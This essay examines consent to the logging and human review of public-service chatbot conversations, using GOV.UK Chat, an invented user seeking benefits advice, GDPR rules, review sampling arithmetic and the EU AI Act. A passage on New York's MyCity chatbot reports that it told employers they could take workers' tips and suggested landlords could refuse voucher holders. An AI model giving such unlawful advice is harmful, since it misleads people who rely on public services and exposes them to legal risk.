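# Consent to the logging and review of conversations with public-service chatbots

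## What chatbot logs contain and what consent requires

Governments and aid agencies run chatbots that answer questions about benefits, health, housing and asylum. In Britain the Government Digital Service (GDS), the team behind the GOV.UK website, opened GOV.UK Chat to all users of its mobile app in May 2026. That September the United States launched America.gov, a portal that draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). The operator of such a service can keep a log of each conversation's messages, answers and technical data. Staff or software review some of the logs to judge how the service performs. GDS asks people to agree to its use of their data before they start. Whether tapping "I agree" amounts to consent depends on what the log holds, who reads it, and what the person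 understood and was free to refuse.

Selam, an invented user, arrived in the country eight months ago. She has borrowed her sister-in-law's phone for the evening and uses it to tell a benefits chatbot that her husband hits her. She asks whether the payments will stop if she takes her son and leaves.

Suppose her chatbot works like GOV.UK Chat. Two Government Digital Service (GDS) documents from October 2025, the transparency record *DSIT* and the privacy notice *GOV.UK Chat*, describe the route a message takes. GDS was then testing the chatbot on at most 2,000 people. It has since extended the privacy notice from testers to all users of the app.

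### The path of a message

GOV.UK Chat requires users to sign in, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) uses a code tied to that sign-in to group a person's questions into one history. New users see three introductory screens, the last of which explains how GDS uses conversation data. *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, 2026) describes that screen's purpose as "framing consent". But the screens appear only on first use. Selam has borrowed her sister-in-law's phone until the morning. If her sister-in-law set up the chatbot last month and is still signed in, Selam won't see the screens, and her question will be added to her sister-in-law's history under her sister-in-law's consent.

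Software then compares the message with a few fixed patterns. Text with an @ in the middle is probably an email address, sixteen digits in a row are probably a bank card number, and phone numbers have a pattern too. If anything matches, the system blocks the question and tells the user why. Selam's message matches nothing, so the system writes it to an encrypted database. In its launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the Government Digital Service (GDS) wrote that the system filters out any personal information people provide. The privacy notice is the safer guide. In it, GDS warns that it will process any personal data the filters miss, and filters of this kind miss anything without a recognisable format.

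The system searches an index of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages for passages close in meaning to the question. A language model (Anthropic's Claude, running in Amazon cloud accounts that GDS controls) writes a reply from those passages. Another automated check assesses the reply's tone and quality and whether it gives advice, and withholds any reply that fails. The question is already in the database by then, and stays there even if the reply is withheld. The log holds Selam's words, the reply and details of the model's intermediate responses. GDS says Anthropic has no access to the log.

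Members of the GDS team who have permission can open the conversation in an administration tool, which records each access. GDS also analyses questions and answers in BigQuery, a Google database service. The pilots give a rough idea of how likely it is that a stranger reads about Selam's husband. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), people asked 23,838 questions in the first pilot, and the team manually scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, under 5 per cent. In the smaller app trial, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 of 2,670 questions, or half. GDS uses both subject experts and automated tools to review answers, so some reviewed answers may never reach a human reader.

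Under the October 2025 notice, GDS keeps the conversation on its servers for 12 months. Selam can clear the history on the phone, which GDS suggests to people who share devices. That hides her question from her sister-in-law but doesn't delete the server copy. The 12-month period is a policy choice, since another British government assistant keeps its transcripts for 90 days, according to *Privacy policy AI assistant trial*. During that time, GDS will hand over data where the law requires it, for example under a court order or to prevent fraud. The mention of fraud is relevant to somebody asking how a change in her household affects her payments.

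### Personal data, notice and legal basis

Selam's message is personal data even though she gave no name. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, defines personal data as any information related to an "identified or identifiable natural person" (quoted in Vesala, Rauti and colleagues, 2026, *Examining Transparency Requirements for AI-Based Chatbots and Websites*). Anyone who knows the family may easily recognise a recent arrival with a son, a violent husband and a benefits claim, and the sign-in code links the message to an account. The message is also personal data about the husband, who has not agreed to anything.

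Messages like hers are common enough to plan for. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found personal health data in 21.31 per cent of them. They rated 3.62 per cent as high or extreme privacy risks because of stigmatised conditions, direct identifiers or precise locations. People can talk to ChatGPT about any subject, so a benefits chatbot that warns people not to enter personal details may well collect less. But warnings won't stop everyone. A commenter on GDS's launch post, a public web page, asked for help with an e-visa and gave a passport number and a visa application number, both since blanked out.

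Redaction, the removal of identifying details, gives only limited protection. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research that people tell chatbots about their nationality, religion and relatives. The rest of a conversation can still identify a person after names are removed, a problem that *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) raises about commercial chatbots.

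Data protection law puts two separate duties on whoever keeps such a log. One is notice, which means telling people how the organisation will use their data. Vesala and colleagues list what the GDPR requires a notice to contain: who is responsible, the purposes, the legal basis, who else receives the data, how long the data is kept, and the person's rights, including the right to complain. They also examined 12 chatbots on the websites of Finnish wellbeing services counties, the regional bodies that run health and social care. Users did not get clear information that they were dealing with AI, and the websites did not disclose enough about the personal data they sent to third parties. The sample is small and comes from one country, but the people who use these services include those who are sick and frightened.

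The other duty is to have a legal basis, a reason from a fixed list that permits the use of personal data. The European Data Protection Board's guide *Process personal data lawfully* gives six: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, a person's vital interests, and the organisation's own legitimate interests. An organisation must give notice whichever basis it uses. The Government Digital Service (GDS) relies on consent for people who use the chatbot. For people who write to its support desk, it relies on its public task, as its *User support privacy notice* explains, so nobody would ask for Selam's consent if she sent the same sentence there. Support desk staff delete bank details or National Insurance numbers at once.

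### The conditions of valid consent

The idea that consent must meet conditions comes from medicine and research, and largely from their abuses. After the Nazi experiments on prisoners, the Nuremberg Code made the voluntary consent of the subject "absolutely essential", in the words that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) quotes. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee study withheld effective treatment from poor Black men in order to watch the course of syphilis. A national commission responded to this history in 1979 with *The Belmont Report*, now on the website of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in the chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* of their 1986 history of the subject, found wide agreement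 on five elements. Applied to a chatbot log, they come to this:

- Disclosure: the operator tells the person what it will record, why, and who will see it.
- Comprehension: the person understands what the operator has disclosed.
- Voluntariness: the person decides without coercion, which the Belmont commission defined as an overt threat of harm, and without undue influence, such as an improper reward.
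- Capacity, which Faden and Beauchamp call competence: the person is able to make this particular decision at this particular time.
- An act of agreement, such as a signature, a spoken yes or a tap.

Faden and Beauchamp did not think that checking off the list was enough to establish consent. They distinguished two meanings of informed consent that people routinely confuse. The first is an autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally gives someone else permission to act, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. The second is whatever satisfies an institution's rules.

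Real authorisation and valid paperwork can each exist without the other. Their example of real authorisation without valid paperwork is a 19-year-old who, after long thought, agrees to give her twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is 21. For the reverse, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient had not. Even if Selam has her own account and taps the screen herself, the tap would show only that the screen appeared and was touched, and it could easily count as valid consent without her having understood what she agreed to.

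How much understanding counts as substantial is disputed, but Faden and Beauchamp offer a way to compare consent procedures without settling that question. Other things being equal, the better procedure yields more real authorisations, turns away fewer people who have truly agreed, and accepts fewer who have not. A designer can use this test to compare two versions of a consent screen. A version that gets more taps but leaves fewer people able to explain what they tapped would do badly.

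Faden and Beauchamp confine "informed consent" to medical care and research, which is an objection to using any of this for chatbots, since a question about benefits is neither. However, the Belmont commission's reason for separating care from research fits the case rather well. Care aims only at the good of the individual patient, while research aims at knowledge that others can use. The answer Selam receives is for her, but when a reviewer scores it three weeks later, the review mainly helps whoever asks next, and she bears the risk. GDS calls its pilots one of the largest user research exercises it has run.

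### Four permissions in one tap

To use GOV.UK Chat, people must agree to the terms set out in *GOV.UK Chat* (2025) by the Government Digital Service (GDS). They acknowledge that GDS will collect data as the privacy notice describes, and they agree not to enter personal data. Selam enters personal data in her first sentence, and she could hardly ask her question without doing so.

An operator might take a single tap of this kind to permit four different things:

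1. Using the chatbot. Software processes the message for as long as it takes to answer.
2. Storing the conversation. The words remain after the answer has arrived, partly for the user's own benefit, since a history lets her pick up where she left off.
3. Letting a person read it. An employee or contractor sees what she wrote and judges the reply.
4. Reusing it. The operator, or someone else, turns the log to another purpose, such as training a model, academic research or a fraud inquiry.

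A service can answer a question without keeping the conversation, keep it for software to score without ever showing it to a person, or let reviewers read it but forbid every other use. GDS does not train the models behind its chatbot. By contrast, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, Google and Meta state that they may train on conversations, and neither offers a clear way to opt out.

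The distinctions matter because a sensible person could accept some of these uses and refuse others. Selam might not mind a stranger in another city reading her words if it helped the next woman get a better answer, but she might be terrified of their reaching the office that pays her. A single tap to accept every use cannot record that difference. The recitals, or explanatory preamble, of the GDPR, as published on EUR-Lex, address this kind of bundling. They presume that consent is not free if people cannot agree separately to separate uses where separate agreement would be appropriate.

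### The conflict, and why a public service sharpens it

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells Selam that her payments will stop, and she stays with her husband. She will not complain, because she does not know the answer was wrong. The log may be the only record of the error, and without logs nobody can find and correct such answers. But the same log contains the sentence that could put her in danger if his family saw it.

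The two risks in her case, acting on a wrong answer and being exposed by a log, tend to fall on the same people. GDS makes users responsible for checking answers and links each answer to its source pages. A person who reads English with difficulty gets little from those links and is more likely to act on a mistake. Often the same person has an uncertain immigration status, a shared phone or a household that officials might ask about, and so has more to lose from a record of the conversation. Deleting every log would protect her from exposure, but it would leave the bad answers uncorrected for others like her.

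Commercial chatbots pose some of this problem too. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study about sexual and reproductive health, eleven of the women thought chatbots were riskier than the other sources they had used. Six raised the possibility that the government could subpoena their conversations, which it would already have if it ran the chatbot itself.

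GDS does not pay benefits, and GOV.UK Chat has no access to the data people enter in services such as Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. But a newcomer has little reason to know how departments are divided. This separation may also weaken, because some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, and GDS is working on ways to hand users over to departments' own support staff.

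The other difference is that someone who dislikes one company's chatbot can use another company's, but there is only one state to ask for benefits. The GDS chatbot is optional, though. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users in May 2026, and that those who sign in can choose whether to turn the chatbot on. The government also promised in *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* (2026) to keep its helplines open. This gives many people a real choice, but less of one to someone who has a phone for one evening and cannot safely speak aloud in the flat.

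The Belmont Report gives threatening to withdraw health services to which a person is entitled as an example of undue influence. It also names welfare patients among the groups researchers might select because they are easy to manipulate. Selam depends on the payments and may think she has to agree to the consent screen to keep receiving them, even though nobody at GDS is threatening her.

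## Deciding which conversations must be kept and read

If Selam believes she has to tap "I agree" to keep her payments, the operator should at least ask for no more than the service needs. Most purposes can be met with less than a full log tied to an account, like the one GOV.UK Chat keeps.

### What each purpose requires

| Purpose | Text of the conversation | Identity | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
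| Running the conversation | All of it, until the exchange ends | A temporary session code | No use |
| Security | Messages that look like attacks | An account or device code, to block repeat attackers | Enough to follow trends |
| Measuring accuracy | A random sample of questions and answers | None | Enough to publish the result |
| Investigating a complaint | The whole of one conversation | A reference number or an account | No use |
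| Improving the service | Failed exchanges, until staff have written test questions from them | None | Enough to find topics that go unanswered |
| Research | Depends on the question | Only to link conversations to other records | Often enough |

A security team needs to read only a small part of the log. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that people made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into a harmful or inappropriate reply during the two GOV.UK Chat pilots, and that the safeguards stopped all of them. Those attempts made up at most 2 per cent of the 26,508 questions users asked, so a security team had no reason to read the rest.

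Complaints are harder, because nobody knows in advance which conversation will matter. Suppose Selam's payments stop six weeks later and a support worker helps her complain. Staff need to see what the chatbot told her that evening, but the conversation is in her sister-in-law's history. If the screen had shown a reference number, Selam could have written it down, and staff could find the conversation without knowing who she was. This works only if the operator keeps everyone's conversations for as long as complaints are likely to arrive. Complaints are therefore the best reason to keep every conversation, but they don't justify reading one until a complaint comes in.

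Staff need to read real failed conversations to improve a chatbot, but they do not need to keep them for long. In the web pilot, GDS noticed that some people phrased questions in ways the chatbot could not answer with confidence, so they got no answer. The team then enabled the chatbot to ask a clarifying question, and it now answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. GDS also keeps sets of test questions, each paired with an ideal answer. Once staff have rewritten a real failure as a test question, with the personal details changed, they can run it against every new version of the chatbot and no longer need the original.

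### What reviewers found in Britain and New York

The GOV.UK Chat pilots show roughly how much a careful team reads. In the web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. Besides the 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, staff scored 419 conversations by hand and studied just 29 in detail. The later app test ran for four weeks with 641 people, and the team reviewed 1,338 answers. Measured accuracy rose from 76 per cent at the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent.

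Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. The Government Digital Service (GDS) automated part of the scoring, using a language model to assess, among other things, factual precision (how much of what the answer states is right) and factual recall (how much of what it should state is there). GDS credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better underlying models, so the rise does not measure the effect of reading logs.

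Much of the other evidence came from people who had agreed to take part in research. GDS ran 99 usability tests, each with five timed tasks, and asked 15 people to keep diaries of their use for a week. An operator can use such studies to learn a lot about whether people understand an answer, without having to read strangers' conversations.

New York City also had logs, but its officials judged the answers in them too favorably. The city opened its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to explain its rules to business owners. In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY typed in their own questions and found, without needing any logs, that the chatbot advised people to break the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing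 vouchers. The city added disclaimers and corrected some answers, but it kept the chatbot online and in March 2025 extended it to general city services.

By late 2025 the city's technology office was claiming that the chatbot was over 95 per cent accurate. Auditors disputed this in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The office had calculated the rate as a share of the prompts it recorded as question-and-response pairs, rather than of all the questions people asked. Using all the questions, the auditors got rates between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent for August 2025. The office's report for that month recorded no inconsistent answers. Yet when the auditors asked twice where a restaurant could put its trash, the chatbot first said it had no information and then answered in detail.

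The two sides also disagreed about user ratings. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated only 70 answers, 50 of them badly. The city divided the 50 bad ratings by the total number of questions and put negative feedback at about 2 per cent, which counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors divided them by the 70 ratings and got 71 per cent. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often the chatbot failed, because annoyed people may be more likely to rate an answer, and people who believed a wrong answer have no reason to rate it badly. About 97 per cent of the questions had no rating, and the only way to find out how the chatbot handled them is to read some of those conversations.

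Real messages also contain wording that officials who write test questions in tidy English may not think of. The auditors got nothing useful from the chatbot when they asked for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but they got a detailed answer when they moved "kid" to the end. They warned that such faults could most affect people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

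In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and promised to scrap it to save about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down. A law passed in 2025 requires the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to examine tools like this one and handle public complaints about them. The office was due by June 2026, but in July there was no sign of it, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

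### How many conversations to read

Suppose a certain fault occurs in a proportion *p* of conversations. The chance that one conversation, picked at random, is free of it is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* conversations are all free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a fault that occurs in one conversation in 1,000, this reaches 95 per cent when *n* is 2,995. Dividing three by the fault rate gives a close estimate, 3,000. Likewise, three divided by the number of conversations read is roughly the lowest fault rate that reviewers can expect to catch.

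| Sample read | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing | Chance of seeing a fault that occurs once per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 419 conversations | 0.71% | 34% |
| 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | 0.28% | 66% |
| 1,338 answers | 0.22% | 74% |
| 3,000 conversations | 0.10% | 95% |

The first three rows use the sample sizes from the GOV.UK Chat pilots. By this arithmetic, reading 419 conversations reliably reveals a fault only if it affects more than about 0.7 per cent of all conversations. A fault that affects one in 1,000 would probably be missed.

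That matters once a service grows. In the seven weeks between GOV.UK Chat's quiet release in the app and its official launch, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service. A fault in one answer per 1,000 would have reached about 15 people. Few would care about a wrong opening time, but telling 15 women in Selam's position that leaving would end their payments would be a serious failure.

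The formula rests on four assumptions, and real reviews can break all of them:

- Reviewers pick conversations at random. If they read only those with a bad rating, they miss the people who believed a wrong answer.
- The conversations are independent of one another. Answers within one conversation tend to fail together, so 1,000 answers from 300 conversations are worth less than 1,000 from separate ones.
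- The fault rate stays the same. A new model or a change to the guidance can alter it overnight, and then the old sample describes a chatbot that no longer exists.
- Reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, they need about 6,000 conversations instead of 3,000. A fluent, wrong reply about benefits can easily get past somebody who does not know the benefit rules.

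An operator can measure overall accuracy by reading far fewer conversations than it would need to find rare faults. If 90 per cent of a random sample of 419 conversations were satisfactory, the true figure would probably be within three percentage points of that. So an operator can publish a credible accuracy score from a few hundred conversations and still know almost nothing about the chatbot's rarest and worst mistakes.

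Reading more selectively can close part of this gap. Suppose that 2 per cent of conversations concern leaving a violent partner, and that the chatbot gets one in 20 of those wrong. That is one fault per 1,000 conversations overall, so reviewers who read at random need to read about 3,000. If software first picks out the conversations on that subject, they need to read only 59, but those are among the conversations people would least want a stranger to read. An operator should therefore start with test questions, as the reporters in New York did, and read real conversations on the subject only to learn what the tests cannot show, such as how frightened people phrase the question.

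### What refusals do to the evidence

All this assumes that the log contains every conversation. Suppose an operator lets people refuse logging and still use the chatbot, and 20 per cent refuse. Suppose also that 6 per cent of their conversations go wrong, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else's. Those who refuse might be people with complicated immigration cases, who have more to hide and ask harder questions.

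Of 10,000 conversations, 2,000 are missing from the log because the users refused logging. Faults occurred in 120 of those and in 160 of the 8,000 that the operator kept. The true fault rate is 2.8 per cent, but the log shows 2 per cent. The users who refused make up a fifth of all users and had 43 per cent of the faults. Reading all 8,000 logged conversations would not correct the figure, because the other 120 faults are not in the log.

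The size of the error is the share of people who refuse multiplied by the difference between the two fault rates, here 20 per cent of four percentage points. The operator knows the share who refuse but not the difference in fault rates. From the log alone, it could conclude only that the true rate lies between 1.6 per cent, if none of the refusers' conversations went wrong, and 21.6 per cent, if all of them did.

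GOV.UK Chat avoids this gap by making data collection a condition of use. Its log covers everyone who uses it, but people who object to data collection get no answers from it.

Health researchers have studied the same problem for years. They call it consent bias, a difference between the people who agree to the use of their records and the people who don't. In *REPRESENT*, a study at a large Swiss hospital, staff wrote to 44,819 former patients to ask for general consent to research on their data, and 23 per cent signed. Compared with the people who never replied, those who signed were older, had more illnesses and were more often Swiss (64 per cent against 48 per cent). If a public-service chatbot's log under-represented foreigners to that degree, it would leave out many of the people most likely to need the chatbot.

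How an organisation asks for consent can also change who ends up in the data. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a randomised trial that invited people with angina to a clinic. Of those who had to opt in, 38 per cent came, compared with 50 per cent of those who had to opt out. The opt-out group was also in poorer health, so some of the sicker patients seem to have stayed away when they had to opt in, whereas the Swiss request attracted sicker patients. However, there is little evidence on opting out. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review of research that reused health records, found only two studies that had tried it.

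Some researchers have found less bias. *Consenting to health record linkage* examined a long-running British household survey and found that consent varied with people's social and demographic traits but not with their health. *Analysis of four studies in a comparative framework reveals* compared British surveys and concluded that the factors linked to consent were specific to each study, so it is unwise to apply one service's correction to another. Health records also differ from conversations with a benefits chatbot. People who refuse consent may differ from everyone else in ways that matter, but the operator cannot assume it knows in which direction.

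These researchers could measure the bias because they already knew something about the people who said no. In Taiwan, for example, *Record linkage research and informed consent* (Huang, Shih and colleagues, 2007) compared those who agreed with those who refused among 14,611 adults who had just answered a health survey. A chatbot operator that respects a refusal has no such survey answers to use. It can keep anonymous counts for everyone, such as how many questions went unanswered in each language, and see whether the refusers' totals look different. It can also write test questions with organisations that know the missing groups, or invite members of those groups to paid research sessions. These methods won't recover the missing 120 faults, but they may show the operator that its 2 per cent is too low.

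### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider, the body that develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the body that uses the system. A ministry that builds its own chatbot can be both provider and deployer. Each must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

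None of these articles expressly requires a chatbot's operator to keep transcripts. A record of events could consist of the time, the model version, the pages the model drew on and whether an automated check blocked the reply. Staff probably could not spot a wrong answer about benefits from such a record, so the operator of a high-risk chatbot may well need to keep some of the text of conversations.

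The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on public benefits and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. A system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

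Many information chatbots will never come under these rules, because the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that answers common questions from asylum or visa applicants, guides them to the right forms and books appointments. The Commission places it outside the high-risk category because it serves applicants rather than helping officials examine their cases. A high-risk system stays in that category even if a human makes the final decision.

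The high-risk systems listed on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include one that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits, and a chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is. The Commission gives no example of a chatbot that answers benefit claimants' general questions, but the asylum example suggests that such a chatbot would not be high-risk. These are draft guidelines, on which the Commission invited comments until 23 July 2026, and the final version could classify systems differently.

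A service could also move from giving information to evaluating eligibility as it develops. A chatbot that explains to Selam how a separation generally affects payments is giving information. If it asked for her income and new address and then told her whether she still qualified, it would look much more like a system that evaluates eligibility. GDS, which is outside the EU, is already experimenting with AI that completes tasks on the user's behalf.

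Providers of chatbots outside the high-risk category must still design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, confirms that the postponement does not cover this duty. The 2026 regulation also allows operators of these chatbots, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to use sensitive data such as health information to detect and correct bias. That could help an operator check whether its chatbot fails some groups more often than others. But this permission does not require operators to keep logs, so the operator of an ordinary information chatbot cannot cite the AI Act as a legal obligation to store what Selam wrote.

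## Deciding whether people are free to refuse

An operator that cannot cite a law requiring it to keep logs needs another legal basis for keeping them. European and British regulators tell public bodies to avoid relying on consent in most cases because people who depend on a service may not feel able to refuse, even though consent seems to leave the decision with them.

### Why regulators distrust consent given to the state

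Article 7 of the GDPR sets the conditions for consent. An organisation must be able to prove that the person consented, and must keep its request separate from other matters. The person can withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Consent is suspect if an organisation refuses to serve people unless they agree to uses of their data that the service does not need.

Under Recital 43 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Recital 43*), consent should not count where a "clear imbalance" between a person and an organisation, in particular a public authority, makes free consent unlikely. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020; reprinted at length in Barnold Law's *Consent in EU Privacy Law*, 2020) add that people dealing with an authority usually have no realistic alternative to its terms. The Board still allows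 a public body to rely on consent if it can show that people could refuse or withdraw without detriment, such as extra costs, intimidation or a worse service. The Red Cross has similar doubts about consent in aid work.

The Board's guidelines are no longer binding in Britain, but the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view. Its *When is consent appropriate?*, now under review because of a change in the law, gives the example of a housing association that asks tenants about past convictions. The association should not rely on consent, even if it needs the information, because people applying for social housing may have few other options. A council that emails a questionnaire to members of its fitness centres can probably rely on consent, since nothing happens to those who ignore it. A harder example is a doctor who offers to pass a cancer patient's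 details to a charity. The patient may fear that refusing will affect the treatment, so the doctor has to make the offer neutrally and explain that refusing won't affect it.

A benefits chatbot is closest to the doctor's case. GDS cannot stop Selam's payments, but she doesn't know that, and whether she feels free to refuse depends on what she believes. An operator that relies on consent therefore has to make sure that refusing will not affect people's payments or their case, and has to tell them so before they choose.

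In *Public bodies, GDPR and consent*, the campaign group medConfidential goes further, arguing that the imbalance between the state and a citizen in need is so great that public bodies "cannot get meaningful consent" at all. That seems too sweeping for a survey about gyms, but it is much harder to dismiss for a woman who needs to know tonight whether she can afford to leave.

### Public task and the other alternatives

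Of the five other legal bases, public task suits most state services. It covers work an authority does in the public interest or as part of its official functions, provided the work has a basis in law and the authority needs the data to do it. The ICO thinks it probably covers many, if not all, of a public authority's activities.

People can still choose whether to use a service when a public body processes their data under public task. The *Guide for local authorities on consent in data protection* (2025), from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), gives the example of someone who can accept or decline help with drug use. The council will keep a record of the referral even if she changes her mind, so asking her to consent to the record would give her "a false sense of control". LOTI advises councils to avoid phrases such as "I agree" and "I consent". If they want confirmation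 that someone has read a notice, they can use "I understand" or "I acknowledge".

Britain's Department for Business and Trade has already run a chatbot this way, in a trial service for exporters. In its *Privacy notice for testing of the AI assistant*, the department relies on public task, names the Act of Parliament behind it and tells users that they can object. It undertakes to remove identifying data within 30 days and asks for consent only for a separate, optional feedback survey. Defra, the environment department, tells users in the *Privacy notice* for its online accounts that they cannot withdraw consent, because it does not rely on consent.

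The right to object partly makes up for that. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object to the use of their data for a public task, for reasons related to their own situation. Unlike someone withdrawing consent, they must give a reason. The authority must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

Whichever basis the operator chooses, it needs a second justification for handling sensitive subjects. If Selam mentions an injury or her religion, the law treats that as special category data, and the operator must meet a further condition, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app privacy notice* names such a condition for the topics people select in the app, since choosing "Health and disability" may reveal something about them. In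 October 2025, GDS named none for what people type into Chat, although a typed question can reveal far more.

Jisc (2017), which provides digital services to British universities and colleges, wanted authorities to use public task only for activities that depend on special state powers, such as tax collection. For work that private bodies also do, Jisc preferred legitimate interests, which it considered more protective. An organisation using legitimate interests must weigh its own purpose against the person's interests, a step that public task does not explicitly require. Authorities cannot fully follow Jisc's advice, because the law bars them from using legitimate interests for their official tasks, but they can still do the same weighing and publish the result.

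India gives the state more freedom to use personal data. Its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unconditional, but section 7 lists uses that need no fresh consent. The state may use personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit if the person has already consented to the state's use of their data for any of these. It may also do so if the data is in a state database that the government has designated for the purpose. So if a woman consented when she applied for subsidised food, another department could rely on that consent when it handles her housing grant.

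Rules issued in November 2025 require Indian authorities to use only the data they need, keep it secure and tell people whom to contact. These duties are due to take effect in May 2027. But the Act contains no general right to object, so an Indian claimant has less protection than a European one once the state stops asking for consent. It is also unclear whether reading chatbot logs to check the answers counts as providing a benefit.

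### How GOV.UK Chat asks

GDS relies on consent for the people who use Chat. It relies on public task for people whose personal data appears on GOV.UK pages, which it filters out before the chatbot searches them. (In the October 2025 notice, the Government Digital Service calls this basis public task but cites the paragraph on legitimate interests.)

A user opts in to Chat and then sees the three introductory screens. According to the Government Digital Service, the first two cover what Chat is for and the risk of AI mistakes, so only the third concerns her data. The terms of use ask her to "acknowledge" the data collection, the wording LOTI recommends to councils that are *not* asking for consent. She could reasonably wonder whether she is deciding about her data or only about using the chatbot.

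In practice, a user can decide only whether to use the chatbot, because Chat has no setting that gives answers without storing the conversation. GDS could argue that it needs the stored conversation to provide the service, since people can return to an earlier exchange, but someone who wants a single answer doesn't need GDS to keep her question for 12 months. Consent is a weak basis for compulsory storage whether or not the service needs the data. If it does, consent is the wrong basis on the European Data Protection Board's reasoning. If it doesn't, consent given as a condition of using the service is presumed not to be free, with very few exceptions.

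Other parts of the same app work differently. According to GDS, people can refuse to share statistics about their use of the app and still use it, and they can change their minds in the settings. If they refuse the data collection that notifications depend on, they lose only the notifications. The list of their previous searches stays on the phone, where GDS cannot see it.

Article 7 requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, but withdrawing from Chat takes more effort than joining. People agree by tapping a screen. In the October 2025 notice, GDS told those who wanted to withdraw from the test, and have the statistics about their use deleted, to contact its privacy team. Writing to the team takes more work, particularly for someone who finds it hard to write in English.

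Clearing a conversation does not delete the server copy, though users may think it does. In its help page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025, updated March 2026), GDS says that clearing chats will "remove your previous messages" and make later answers more accurate. The page does not mention that the server copy remains, so users have to learn this from the privacy notice. The 12-month storage period seems to have continued after the test, since Freelance Informer's article *Self-employed* also gives 12 months, quoting a slightly different wording of the notice after the launch.

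### Whether the website and the telephone are real alternatives

GDS's best defence is that nobody has to use Chat. The European Data Protection Board accepts that people have a real choice if the same organisation offers a genuinely equivalent service without the extra use of data. Another organisation's service does not count. GDS runs both Chat and the GOV.UK website, so the website can qualify. GDS cannot rely on the telephone lines for benefits and tax in the same way, because other departments run them and it cannot promise that they will stay open or answer quickly. This holds even though the Board had competing businesses in mind and a citizen may see all departments as one government.

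For many people, the website is a good substitute for Chat. The Government Digital Service (GDS) named search and navigation as the alternatives in its October 2025 transparency record. Its research had found Chat faster and easier than browsing alone, but comparable to search. When a reader of the launch post asked about people without smartphones, GDS replied that the website works in a browser on any device. People can read the website's guidance without signing in, and GDS relies on consent for its analytics, according to GOV.UK's *Privacy notice*. Someone who reads English well may lose a few minutes by refusing Chat, but gains some privacy.

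Selam would lose more, because her question touches on benefits, separation and perhaps her right to stay in the country, which GOV.UK covers on different pages. GDS found that Chat's ability to combine several pages made it a better starting point than search for exploring a topic. To use search well, she would need to guess the official terms for her situation and work out which rules apply. For the people who gain most from the chatbot, the website is often the worst substitute, so their consent is the least free.

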